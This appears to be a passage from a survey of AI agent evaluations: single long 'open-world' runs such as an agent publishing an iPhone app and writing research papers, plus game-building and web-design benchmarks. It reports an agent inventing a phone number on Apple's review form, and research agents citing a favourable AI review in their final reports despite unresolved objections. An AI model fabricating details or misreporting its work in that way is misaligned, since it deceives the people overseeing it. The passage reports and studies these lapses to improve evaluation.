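Some researchers give an agent one long, realistic task and document everything that happens, which reveals more about how the agent works than counting contest entries does. Kapoor and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, call this an open-world evaluation and make the best case for learning from single runs. They accept that such runs are easy to dismiss as unscientific, because each is a sample of one that nobody can repeat exactly, but they think the runs can reveal abilities and failures that benchmarks miss.

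They identify an open-world evaluation by five loose criteria:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services, and not in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks, so evaluators can study each closely.
- People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- Evaluators judge the run mainly by reading the agent's logs, not by computing an average score.

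An open-world evaluation doesn't have to meet all five criteria. Anthropic's C compiler project qualifies even though its agents worked in a sandbox, because it meets most of the others. Using an agent for real work doesn't qualify unless someone systematically documents what the agent did. Toumbourou's birthday game comes close, since the post includes the prompt and describes the agent's reasoning, but the aim was to make a present rather than to evaluate the agent.

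### How benchmarks can mislead in both directions

Benchmarks can overstate ability because a task precise enough to grade automatically can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning, a lab rewards a model for outputs that pass an automatic check, so the lab can train the model on tasks much like those in a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues note that some evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, are also training platforms. Keeping the test tasks secret helps only partly, because the secret tasks may closely resemble the public ones. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as vague requests and unexpected events.

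Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail a task it could otherwise do because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. A person could solve the puzzle in seconds, but nobody can stand by to do that for hundreds of tasks. A benchmark also can't include hundreds of projects as expensive as the C compiler.

Long runs don't fully avoid these problems. A famous project can become a training target, as the pelican could, and an agent with web access may find someone else's solution. The group acknowledges the second problem and adds that hints accumulate on the web over time, so repeating a task a year later is not a fair comparison.

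The main argument for open-world evaluations is that only estimating average performance requires a large sample. To find the upper bound of an agent's ability, evaluators can give it a generous budget, clear incidental obstacles and study one run. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because another prompt or harness might have worked, so single runs are better evidence of what agents can do than of what they can't.

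### An iPhone app for $1,000

The group runs these evaluations through a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first experiment, published in April 2026, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness for long-running work.

The team asked for a simple app because many other tests had already examined whether agents can write code. They wanted to know whether an agent could handle the rest of the process, including obtaining security certificates, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's questionnaires and responding to its reviewers. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

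The agent took about 45 minutes and about $25 to build a breathing-exercise app, complete the paperwork and submit the app to Apple. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent spent roughly $975 checking for a decision. The team had set it to check every 5 minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, delegated the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400.

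People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or technical faults, including a crash of the harness and a security prompt that Apple doesn't let software approve. The fifth was avoidable because the team had already given the agent the login details it couldn't find. When the team replied, the agent found a stored access key and continued.

The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team noticed the fake number only when they reviewed the logs. They had told the agent they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. Kapoor and colleagues use this mistake to show why evaluators should read logs, since a benchmark that checked only whether Apple published the app would have recorded a success.

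The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore weak evidence of quality, and the experiment shows little about whether the agent could design an app that people would enjoy.

The result was mainly a warning about spam. The initial setup took about eight hours of human work and $50, but a spammer would need to do it only once. Even at a 5% success rate, about the lowest plausible rate after a single success, building and submitting apps until Apple accepted one would cost about $500 on average, excluding the cost of checking for decisions. A spammer can afford many failures, so the best an agent can do matters more than how reliably it does it. The team told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it.

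### Two research papers that experts rejected

The project's July 2026 follow-up, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested more open-ended work and introduced "shadow evaluations." The researchers had an agent work independently on the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the result. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

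The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers that an AI wrote them. But conference review is unreliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, so this method has the same selection problem as demonstrations.

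The team took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper, on "personas", addressed whether a language model's personality can be separated into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The second addressed how to build an alarm for when new data makes TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, less accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate credits for computing hardware.

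Both agents produced complete papers with little human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also supplied code to reproduce their results. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this favourable verdict in their final reports. The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
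|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The TabPFN agent tested several warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own alarm beat two existing methods on artificial data, but its score fell from 0.76 there to 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent also compared its alarm with its own recreation of a rival method, even though the original code was public.

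In the personas paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The paper's reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this could be circular, because a model might learn the vocabulary without acquiring the trait. A reader could easily miss these flaws in a finished paper full of experiments.

### Why the agents failed

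Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five causes. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, and they rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. They also responded uncreatively to criticism. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

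Third, neither agent abandoned a failing approach and started again. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents also managed their resources badly, finishing with more than half of their model credits unspent. Finally, they lost track of instructions as the work went on, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the weaknesses. The new agent improved on the earlier run by using a real dataset with naturally changing data, but otherwise showed most of the same weaknesses. It managed its budget badly in a different way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

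Two rejections are weak evidence about an agent's success rate. An agent that fails two independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that chance applied to each paper separately, both would fail about half the time. The low scores and similar mistakes across runs are stronger evidence that the agents were far from succeeding.

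The reviewers were not neutral either. They knew that AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way and were co-authors of the evaluation. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reduces one possible bias, favouring a particular agent, by giving each scientist anonymous papers from three agents in random order.

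The results may also be out of date. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both helped make the summer's dull games, and newer models have since made much better ones. But more recent evidence on research still shows a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) reports that two AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers higher for correctness than for novelty or clarity. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder rated none good enough for a conference's main programme. These are only model judgments, but METR's November tests of AI-designed evaluations also suggest this weakness.

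### The limits of single runs

Kapoor and colleagues admit that open-world evaluations can't reliably rank agents. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time and another 40%. If each tries once, there is only a 36% chance that the better agent succeeds and the other fails. There is a 16% chance of the reverse, and a 48% chance that they tie.

Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved. In the research experiment, the team fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read. These are reasonable ways to look for an agent's best performance, but the agents did not produce the final papers unaided.

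Logs help outsiders judge such cases, but a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens of logs, so even a careful analysis may miss something. An expert may also need days to judge the output, which is one reason the follow-up covered only two papers.

### Reporting rules for single runs

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators make single runs more informative by stating which ability they are testing and what a success would imply. People disagreed about Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler partly because some judged how long agents could work productively, while others judged whether the software was fit for use.

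The group also wants evaluators to record every human intervention, analyse and publish the logs, and do dry runs to find faults in the setup. It also recommends reporting costs and having a second agent watch for problems during the run. Most of the earlier projects it surveyed lacked at least one important practice. In one, an OpenAI employee had GPT-5.3 Codex work for 25 hours on a design tool. The model produced about 35,000 lines of code, but the report contained no substantive analysis of what the finished tool could do.

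Runs can't always be reported in full. Kirgis and colleagues withheld one agent's paper and detailed logs because the original research was still unpublished. Keeping the research private kept the answer off the web, but it also meant outsiders couldn't check the run.

### Whether the rules cure selection bias

These rules mostly address selective reporting within a published run. An operator who releases the full log can't easily present a heavily guided project as the agent's own work, or show only the parts that went well.

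The rules do much less about unpublished runs. If many teams try long tasks and only the successful ones publish, readers will overestimate the agent even if every published log is complete and accurate.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates over many attempts where feasible, but long runs are often too expensive to repeat. Building and submitting their own app cost only $25, however, so the team could have had the agent build ten apps for $250 or less and reported how many worked, without sending them all to Apple.

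Dry runs can also introduce selection. If an evaluator adjusts the prompt and harness until a trial goes well, then reports the next run, the result reflects a carefully tuned configuration. That is legitimate for estimating the upper bound of an agent's capability, but a new user may get worse results. CRUX discloses its dry runs. Two of them, on the research questions, produced papers that the team considered too poor to send to the experts.

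The choice of task can matter even more. CRUX published a success with a simple app and, about three months later, a failure with open-ended research. These two results don't show how often agents succeed at long projects, because the team chose both tasks. Sceptics and enthusiasts can each pick tasks they expect to support their view. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and invite people who disagree with them to collaborate on future tests.

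CRUX has taken some steps against selective publication. It published an unsuccessful experiment, and it collected the twelve forecasts before sharing any results, so the forecasters would have noticed if the experiment had gone unpublished. In April it announced the areas it planned to test and a goal of releasing a new evaluation every one to two months. Anthropic's *Claude Plays Pokémon*, which began in February 2025, made withholding a bad result even harder because the company streamed the game live. Viewers could watch the agent stay stuck in one area for about 80 hours.

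The warning to Apple doesn't depend on solving these problems, because one genuine success shows that an agent can get an app published. To estimate a success rate, evaluators would have to announce every run in advance and let someone else choose the tasks, preferably at random from a stated pool. Shadow evaluations would suit this approach because researchers are always writing new papers. A random sample of 30 papers from authors willing to take part would estimate the success rate on such papers to within about 18 percentage points. At $3,000 each, the model credits would cost $90,000, and the evaluators would also have to pay for computing hardware and find experts to review every paper.

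## Benchmarks in which agents build whole games

Anyone can try a small game in a few minutes, whereas an expert may need days to judge a research paper. Researchers can therefore give several agents the same briefs and score every game they build, and several groups did so in 2026. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, uses the widest range of scoring methods.

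### From an empty folder to a playable game

The benchmark has 108 briefs in 14 genres, all modelled on popular commercial games. A full commercial game can last tens of hours, so the researchers cut each large game down to short sections, such as one boss fight or a two-lap kart race. Each brief is 2,500 to 5,100 words long and sets out the rules in detail. In a duel modelled on *League of Legends*, for example, the enemy base has 2,500 health points and takes no damage while its defensive turret stands.

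The agents start with an empty folder, with no template, artwork or testing code, and choose their own software tools. A lead agent writes a plan, and another agent carries it out with subagents. They can download 3D models from the web or generate up to five per game with an outside service. The brief ends with a list of acceptance criteria, and the agents are supposed to keep building and playtesting until the game meets them all.

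Earlier game benchmarks typically capped runs at one or two hours, or at a few hundred steps. In this benchmark, the median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and roughly 700 to 1,070 tool calls, depending on the configuration. The longest build used 14,407 model calls and 2.13 billion tokens. In every configuration, builds that ended in a playable game used 20–30% fewer tool calls than builds that stalled.

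### Scoring the games

For the functional score, an agent writes the acceptance criteria from the rest of the brief before any game exists. Another agent splits each criterion into parts and fixes the list. If a criterion about speed boosters in the kart race has four parts and a game passes three, the game earns 75% for that criterion. Its functional score is the average over all the criteria that the testers could evaluate.

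Because every agent organizes its code differently, no single test program would work on all the games. One game may store the wind-up before an attack as a duration, while another records only when the attack started and when it landed. Agents therefore write new tests for each finished game after reading its code. The requirements stay the same across games, and the expected values must come from the brief, not the game's own output. A reviewing agent can correct a faulty test but can't change the game or the requirements.

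These tests use no screenshots, so they can check that a blow removes the right amount of health but not that the player can see it land. Bai and colleagues therefore add a round of playtesting by agents. A model reads the brief and lists the game's key moments, another agent plays the game and records them, and a model judge scores the recordings. The judge scores 3D presentation by comparing each game with four fixed reference games, and playability by rating how clearly the game responds to the player's actions and how well the player can tell what to do next.

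The researchers checked these scores by damaging games on purpose. Removing the visual effects of a hit lowered the rating for controls but not for presentation, while painting the scenery one flat colour lowered only the presentation rating. The scores therefore respond to the defects they are meant to detect. However, the playtesting agents reached 63% of the recorded moments with the help of software that could set the game's state directly, so a good playability score doesn't show that a player could reach those moments.

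Finally, visitors to a public website play two games built from the same brief and vote for the better one without knowing which agent made each. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into each configuration's expected win rate against an average opponent.

### Equal function, unequal preference

All the scores below are out of 100:

| Configuration | Functional score | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference | Share of comparisons won |
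|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi CLI | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| GLM-5.3 in Zcode | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 | 30.6 |

Functional tests alone would show GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 as almost tied, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. The four preference scores imply that Astra's game would win about 82% of votes against Kimi's game for the same brief.

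This is possible because the functional score gives every criterion equal weight, so a rule that players seldom notice counts as much as the steering. A game whose camera hides the enemy could pass nearly all its tests and still be miserable to play. Players also spend most of an action game acting, but the playtesting agents found that in 86% of the games, the response to players' actions was less clear than the menus and instructions.

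Agent playtesting detected part of what the functional tests missed. On the briefs both configurations completed, Astra's games scored 17.8 points higher than Kimi's for presentation, with a 95% interval of 12.4 to 23.2. But Kimi also scored well above GLM-5.3 in playtesting, and the voters didn't rate it well above GLM-5.3. Bai and colleagues suggest the results differed because the judge saw short, silent clips while the voters played a whole session.

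### Whether debugging habits explain the gap

The researchers think the preferred agents did better mainly because they tested the running game, while the others mostly tested its code. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 spent about 63% of their debugging commands on type checks and isolated unit tests, which can pass without drawing anything on the screen. The two Codex configurations spent about 90% of theirs on full builds, integration tests and live browser checks, which are more likely to reveal camera and control problems.

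The detailed figures support this less well than the summary suggests. Live browser checks alone made up 17% of Kimi's debugging commands and 21% of GLM's, but only 8% of Sol's and 11% of Astra's. Kimi also ran more debugging commands than Astra, so it made about 28 live checks per game to Astra's 14. So the configurations that players liked less opened the game in a browser more often. The Codex configurations instead used 77–83% of their debugging commands to build and test the whole project, compared with 15–18% for the other two. That can reveal parts that don't fit together, but it doesn't necessarily show the agent what a player would see.

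The evidence is also only correlational. Both preferred configurations use OpenAI models in Codex, so anything else they share could explain the votes equally well. For example, their code was shorter, with medians of 2,328 and 2,885 lines, compared with 7,572 for Kimi and 13,824 for GLM. Kimi added an average of 13 downloaded 3D models to each game, and the researchers think it had trouble fitting them into the scene.

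The models may simply differ in visual skill. *GameAtlas* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on individual visual and spatial tasks from game development. Astra scored 69.10 out of 100, Sol 68.17 and Kimi K3 31.19. A model that is much worse at shaping and placing objects would probably make less attractive games no matter how it debugged them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that seeing the game helps agents. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents screenshots of their work and instructions for recording video. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 41.1% to 52.0%, and most other models also improved, but Gemini 3 Flash got slightly worse. The comparison kept the model and harness the same, so it is better evidence of cause and effect, but it measured passed tests, not players' enjoyment.

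Inspecting a game more often doesn't guarantee a better result. In *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2.6 inspected its games on screen about 21 times per task and scored 30.65 out of 100, while GPT-5.5 inspected its games about twice per task and scored 39.49. Testing the debugging explanation directly would require making Kimi K3 debug the way the Codex agents do, running the OpenAI models in Kimi's harness, and collecting new votes.

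The logs are evidence against another explanation, that the agents forgot the brief during such long builds. AI reviewers judged that 96–100% of the actions they sampled served the task, including late in a build, though they did not judge whether the actions worked. In the two long research runs, by contrast, agents lost track of instructions such as the page limit.

### How firm the ranking is

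Bai and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They tested only four configurations and ran each model in only one harness, so their ranking can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. They say the time needed to evaluate each game limits how many runs they can repeat. The configurations also completed different subsets of the briefs, and the functional average leaves out missing runs, so it doesn't show how often a build failed.

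The paper also gives no vote count, although its appendix says that a completed study must disclose one. If Astra really wins 82% of its votes against Kimi, about 20 votes between the two would usually be enough to show that players prefer Astra's games. The preference scores imply that GLM would win about 59% of its votes against Kimi. Confirming a difference that small would take about 240 votes, so the order of these bottom two may well be due to chance. Both figures assume independent votes, and more would be needed if some people voted several times.

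### Letting the agent demonstrate its own game

Luo and colleagues found another way to test games whose controls nobody knows in advance. Their benchmark, from June 2026, has 140 tasks in Godot, a free game engine. Each agent submits a finished game along with recordings of keyboard and mouse input that demonstrate its features. The testers' software replays the input, films the result and passes two frames per second to a model judge, which scores them against a hidden rubric.

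The agent submits recordings of its game, so it chooses which parts the judge sees, much as an operator does with a public demonstration. Unlike an operator, it has to submit a recording for every task and is graded on a rubric it can't see. An agent that leaves out the recordings gets no credit, however good its game. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 2.15, and the researchers found that it often ignored or broke the recording requirement.

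The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 41.46. The rubric is deliberately strict. Full marks require a short section of a game good enough to publish, and a feature built mainly from plain shapes or default buttons can get at most half marks. Content and artwork make up 70% of the score and basic mechanics only 15%. Opus scored 55 for mechanics but 37 for art, so the overall score depends a good deal on the weights the researchers chose.

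The judge gave nearly the same scores when it marked the same recordings ten times. In a small comparison on games by Kimi K2.6, its scores averaged 26.0 and those of human markers averaged 22.7, so an overly harsh judge probably doesn't explain the low scores. Luo and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't measure whether a game is fun. The recordings also have no sound, so the judge misses much of what makes a rhythm or horror game work.

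### When automated scores and human ratings agree

*GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combined automated tests with human ratings, and the two agreed much more closely than in the November study. In this August benchmark from the technology company Tencent, 15 models each built 97 browser games in the Claude Code harness. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 75.8 and Kimi K3 with 71.3.

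An evaluating agent reads each game's code, then plays the game to check that the features work. People rate how the game looks and how it feels to play. Across the 15 models, the automated and human scores had a linear correlation of 0.898.

This is consistent with the result for Astra and Kimi. The 15 models range from weak to very strong, and over such a wide range a model that builds more working features will usually make better games. Human ratings can still differ widely among models with similar automated scores. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 67.0 on the automated measures and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 65.0, but people gave Opus 73.0 and DeepSeek 60.8. The November study has too few configurations, just four, to establish the overall relationship. The correlation between its functional and preference scores is about 0.55, with a 95% interval from about −0.87 to 0.99.

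The two benchmarks also define a complete game differently. Bai and colleagues wrote their requirements before seeing any game. Chen and colleagues collected features from all the finished games, and human reviewers then sorted them into core features and extras. The second method suits creative work because it gives agents credit for good ideas that a brief's author didn't foresee, but its list may omit features that no model built. That could be one reason Opus 5 scored 94.4 for completeness while no configuration reached 65 for function in the later study.

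From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score for extra features rose by 22.4 points, but the rating for player experience rose by only 0.4, which suggests that adding more to a game doesn't make it much more enjoyable. In the benchmark's separate tests of repairing and improving existing games, agents were less reliable at finding hidden faults than at carrying out explicit requests.

Kimi K3's third place here is hard to reconcile with its last place among the November voters, though the rivals and the harness were different. A general weakness at 3D games is not an obvious explanation, because Kimi K3 was the only one of the 15 models to score higher on 3D games than on 2D ones. A weakness in Kimi's own harness could be part of the reason.

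### Testing one skill at a time

It is often hard to tell from a finished game what caused a failure. An object may look too small because the agent modelled it badly, placed it too far away or set the camera wrongly. Sun and colleagues therefore split game development into 91 tasks in eight areas, including animation, scene layout and camera placement. Game development experts wrote the scoring rules, and a program measures the results without a model judge. In one animation check, a copy of the correct movement scored about 63 out of 100 because it started a fifth of a second late. Someone looking only at the key poses could miss that delay.

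Models are still weak at reconstructing an object's shape from pictures. None scored above 54, whereas Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.1 at working out where the camera stood in a known scene. Retries also changed which model ranked first. Gemini 4 Argon led on first submissions, with 60.25 to Astra's 55.95. On most tasks, agents could get feedback on up to five submissions before delivering their final version, and by then Astra led with 69.10 to Gemini's 63.87. Astra's lead over Sol was less than one point, which is too small to mean much given the variation between runs.

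Chi and colleagues also test agents on separate tasks, but inside existing Godot projects. They built 333 tasks, of which 154 came from online tutorials and 179 are variants. For example, an agent may have to add a walking animation from a sheet of images, and a test then checks whether the game plays the right frames. Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 53.8% of the tasks with the help of screenshots and video. On average, agents solved 51.4% of tasks about game logic but only 33.0% of those about 2D graphics. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the 53.8% is out of date as a measure of the best agents.

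These tests are precise because each task has a correct answer, unlike most decisions in an original game. The tasks measure skills that a game designer needs, such as animation, layout and camera work. An agent could be good at all of these without having the judgment to combine them into an interesting game.

### Rebuilding a game after playing it

Benchmarks can also use existing games as the reference. *GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had agents play 100 open-source games without seeing their code and rebuild them in Godot. A model judge then compared recordings of the copies with recordings of the originals, using 10,630 criteria. The criteria were achievable, since GPT-6.1 Sol earned full marks when it played the originals by the same instructions. The best system, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, scored 55.12.

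Most of the lost points were for behaviour missing entirely from the copies, and most of that behaviour came after the opening. Astra earned 69.9% of the points for each game's opening scenario but only 45.7% for later levels, other modes and branches. Agents missed so much mainly because they hardly played the originals. The median length of their longest playthrough was between 21 and 144 seconds, depending on the system. The leading agents rebuilt about 90% of the rules and interactions they encountered, so they were much better at building than at exploring. A short clip of one of these copies would probably show its opening, which is the part agents do best.

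Lu and colleagues also measured the harness's effect on scores. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.24 in Codex and 51.53 in Claude Code, mostly because it played further into the games in Claude Code. A second judge, Gemini 4 Argon, scored the seven systems 6.4 points higher on average but ranked them in the same order. A model judge's rankings can therefore be more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

The scales below differ, so a score of 55 on one benchmark doesn't mean the same as 55 on another:

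| Benchmark | Date | Task | Grading | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameDevBench | 2026 conference version | 333 changes to existing projects | Executable tests | Gemini 3 Pro, 53.8% of tasks |
| GameCraft-Bench | June 2026 | 140 whole games | Replays, hidden rubric and model judge | Claude Opus 4.7, 41.46 |
| GameXpert-Bench | August 2026 | 97 whole games | Live tests by an agent and human ratings | Claude Opus 5, 79.7 |
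| GameAtlas | November 2026 | 91 separate production tasks | Executable checks | GPT-6 Astra, 69.10 |
| GameRecreationBench | November 2026 | 100 games to rebuild | Recordings, rubric and model judge | GPT-6 Astra, 55.12 |

The earlier results are already dated. Opus 4.7 had the best score on the June benchmark, but in August it scored 62.0 on GameXpert-Bench, where Opus 5 scored 79.7. Opus 5 would probably do better on the June benchmark too. Claude Opus 5.5 was out by November, and both Lu et al. and Sun et al. tested it. Neither tested Claude Fable 5.2, which made the overnight birthday game. Kimi has also improved quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55.89 on GameAtlas, compared with 31.19 for Kimi K3.

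### How low scores fit with enjoyable games

By autumn 2026, some people were sharing agent-built games they enjoyed, while the best agents still missed a third or more of the points in most of these tests. Both can be true because a benchmark score measures how many requirements a game meets, and a player may never notice the ones it misses.

*WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 111 browser games in May. An agent played each finished game and labelled it excellent, usable or unusable. A usable game could have minor defects as long as its main part was playable, while an excellent game had to meet all the main requirements reliably. The best configuration made usable games 76.9% of the time but excellent ones only 20.2% of the time. The same set of games therefore looks like a success or a failure depending on whether the tester requires usable games or excellent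 ones. About 22 of the games would be excellent, which is easily enough for an impressive public gallery.

A loose brief is also much easier to satisfy than a detailed one. When Willison asked for a game about appreciating trees, the agent was free to invent rules it could build and leave out anything difficult. In Bai and colleagues' Arena, an agent that replaced a difficult fighting system with a puzzle would fail most of the criteria, even if players loved the puzzle.

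The Arena's harder briefs also set a high standard because they come from commercial games like *Monster Hunter*. These games need responsive controls, a good camera and convincing 3D movement, and agents still find all three features hard. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, every system scored 6 to 16 points lower on 3D games than on 2D ones. Small puzzles can be delightful without any of those three features, and puzzles were the strongest category for six of the seven systems.

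Some of the shared games also improved through rounds of human feedback, which the Arena's builds don't get. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because other shared games came from a single prompt.

The choice of models also explains part of the difference. Bai and colleagues tested no Claude models, although Claude made most of the enjoyable games described earlier. Opus 5.5, the model Willison credited, scored 52.67 on GameRecreationBench. So even a model that can make fun games lost nearly half the points when it had to reproduce someone else's game, including levels it never reached.

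Strict scoring can overestimate how enjoyable a game is as well as underestimate it. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating for player experience in the August tests by Chen and colleagues, 74.4 out of 100, but Willison found the raccoon game it made that month boring. One dull game doesn't disprove an average across 97 games, but the human raters judged how responsive a game was and how it felt from moment to moment, and a game can do well on both and still be dull after a few minutes.

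One player's delight is a different measure again. No general rubric would give points for putting the birthday boy's own relatives in the game.

The Arena's votes come closest to measuring how much strangers enjoy the games, but relative scores can't show whether any of the games are good. When voters mark both games as bad, the preference score treats this as a tie and gives each side half a win. Bai and colleagues record these votes separately, so they could publish how often voters rejected both games.

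## Public votes and model judges for web pages and designs

Two sites use blind comparisons for web pages, like the one that ranks generated games, and each has hundreds of thousands of votes. Arena opened WebDev Arena, a separate site for web pages, in December 2024 and followed it with Code Arena in November 2025. Design Arena, a start-up, collects votes on websites, images, video and other visual work.

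### From a request to a ranking

On WebDev Arena, a visitor typed a request such as "Build a simple chess game", and two unnamed models each wrote an app. The visitor tried both and voted for one, declared a tie or marked both as bad. Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues found in *WebDev Arena* that half of the requests were no longer than 11 tokens, or roughly eight words. Requests that short leave nearly every design decision to the model.

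Many visitors clicked a sample request on the main screen instead of writing their own. The five most common requests, led by a clone of the code editors VS Code and Cursor, came up about 16,000 times. Vichare and colleagues removed repeated prompts, which cut the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but hardly changed the ranking.

The site also limited what the models could make by instructing them to write a single file of React code, with a consistent colour palette and grey boxes in place of images. Willison, in *WebDev Arena*, described it as in effect a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three common tools for building web pages. Most models also had to return their code in a fixed data format. The four models tested without that requirement scored 13 to 89 points higher, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. The votes therefore ranked each model together with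 its instructions and output format, as other tests of agents do.

Code Arena lets agents plan, build and debug a whole app over many steps. According to Briefly's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance*, people judge the result on functionality, usability and fidelity to the request. By 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed 391,241 votes on 90 models.

Design Arena's *Methodology* describes a small tournament in which four anonymous models answer a visitor's request. The visitor compares them in two pairs, then compares the two winners and the two losers, and casts a fifth vote as a tie-breaker. All votes count equally, and the site doesn't filter them. The site marks a model as preliminary until it has enough comparisons, typically 200.

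Neither Design Arena nor Vichare and colleagues report how long voters look at each page. On Design Arena, a vote after five seconds counts as much as one after five minutes.

Both sites turn the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 100-point lead predicts winning 64% of votes. Unlike a simple win rate, the ratings account for the strength of each model's opponents. On Design Arena's leaderboard for agents on 20 November 2026, reproduced by Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, GPT-6.1 Sol had won 50.0% of its comparisons and Claude Fable 5.2 had won 68.8%. Their ratings were almost identical, at 1,360 and 1,363, because Sol had faced stronger opponents.

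The choice of formula can affect the ranking. Design Arena (2025) found an oversight in its earlier Elo system, which updates ratings one result at a time, and switched to Bradley-Terry that October. A study described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Elo rankings depend heavily on the settings the operator chooses. It also found that Bradley-Terry is accurate only when all models have similar numbers of comparisons, and warned that a newer model could otherwise look stronger than it is. The newest models on both sites have relatively few votes.

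### The standings in November 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, gives Code Arena's web-development ratings for 16–22 November. The table sets them beside Design Arena's ratings for agents on 20 November:

| Model | Code Arena | Design Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st, 1,824 ± 16 | 3rd, 1,363 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2nd, 1,819 ± 11 | 1st, 1,442 |
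| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3rd, 1,772 ± 9 | not in the top 7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4th, 1,769 ± 15 | not in the top 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7th, 1,764 ± 8 | 2nd, 1,395 |
| Qwen4-Max | 9th, 1,751 ± 16 | 5th, 1,355 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10th, 1,743 ± 9 | 4th, 1,360 |

Most of these ranks mean little on their own. Fable 5.2's lead on Code Arena predicts it would win about 51% of votes against Opus 5.5, and the seven models from third to ninth place are within 21 points of one another. The gap between second and third is larger, but Opus 5.5 would still lose about 43% of votes against Sonnet 5.5.

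The sites disagree more about the top two models. Design Arena's ratings imply that Opus 5.5 would win 61% of votes against Fable 5.2, even though its average build took 14 minutes and cost $2.58, while Fable's took an hour and cost $13.31. The two sites ran Opus at different effort settings and use different requests, so both results could be right.

Design Arena's agent leaderboards hold 369,458 votes, but one visitor can produce five votes from a single request, so the total may represent only about 74,000 requests. Calculating a margin of error as if every vote were independent would make it too narrow.

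### What a quick choice rewards

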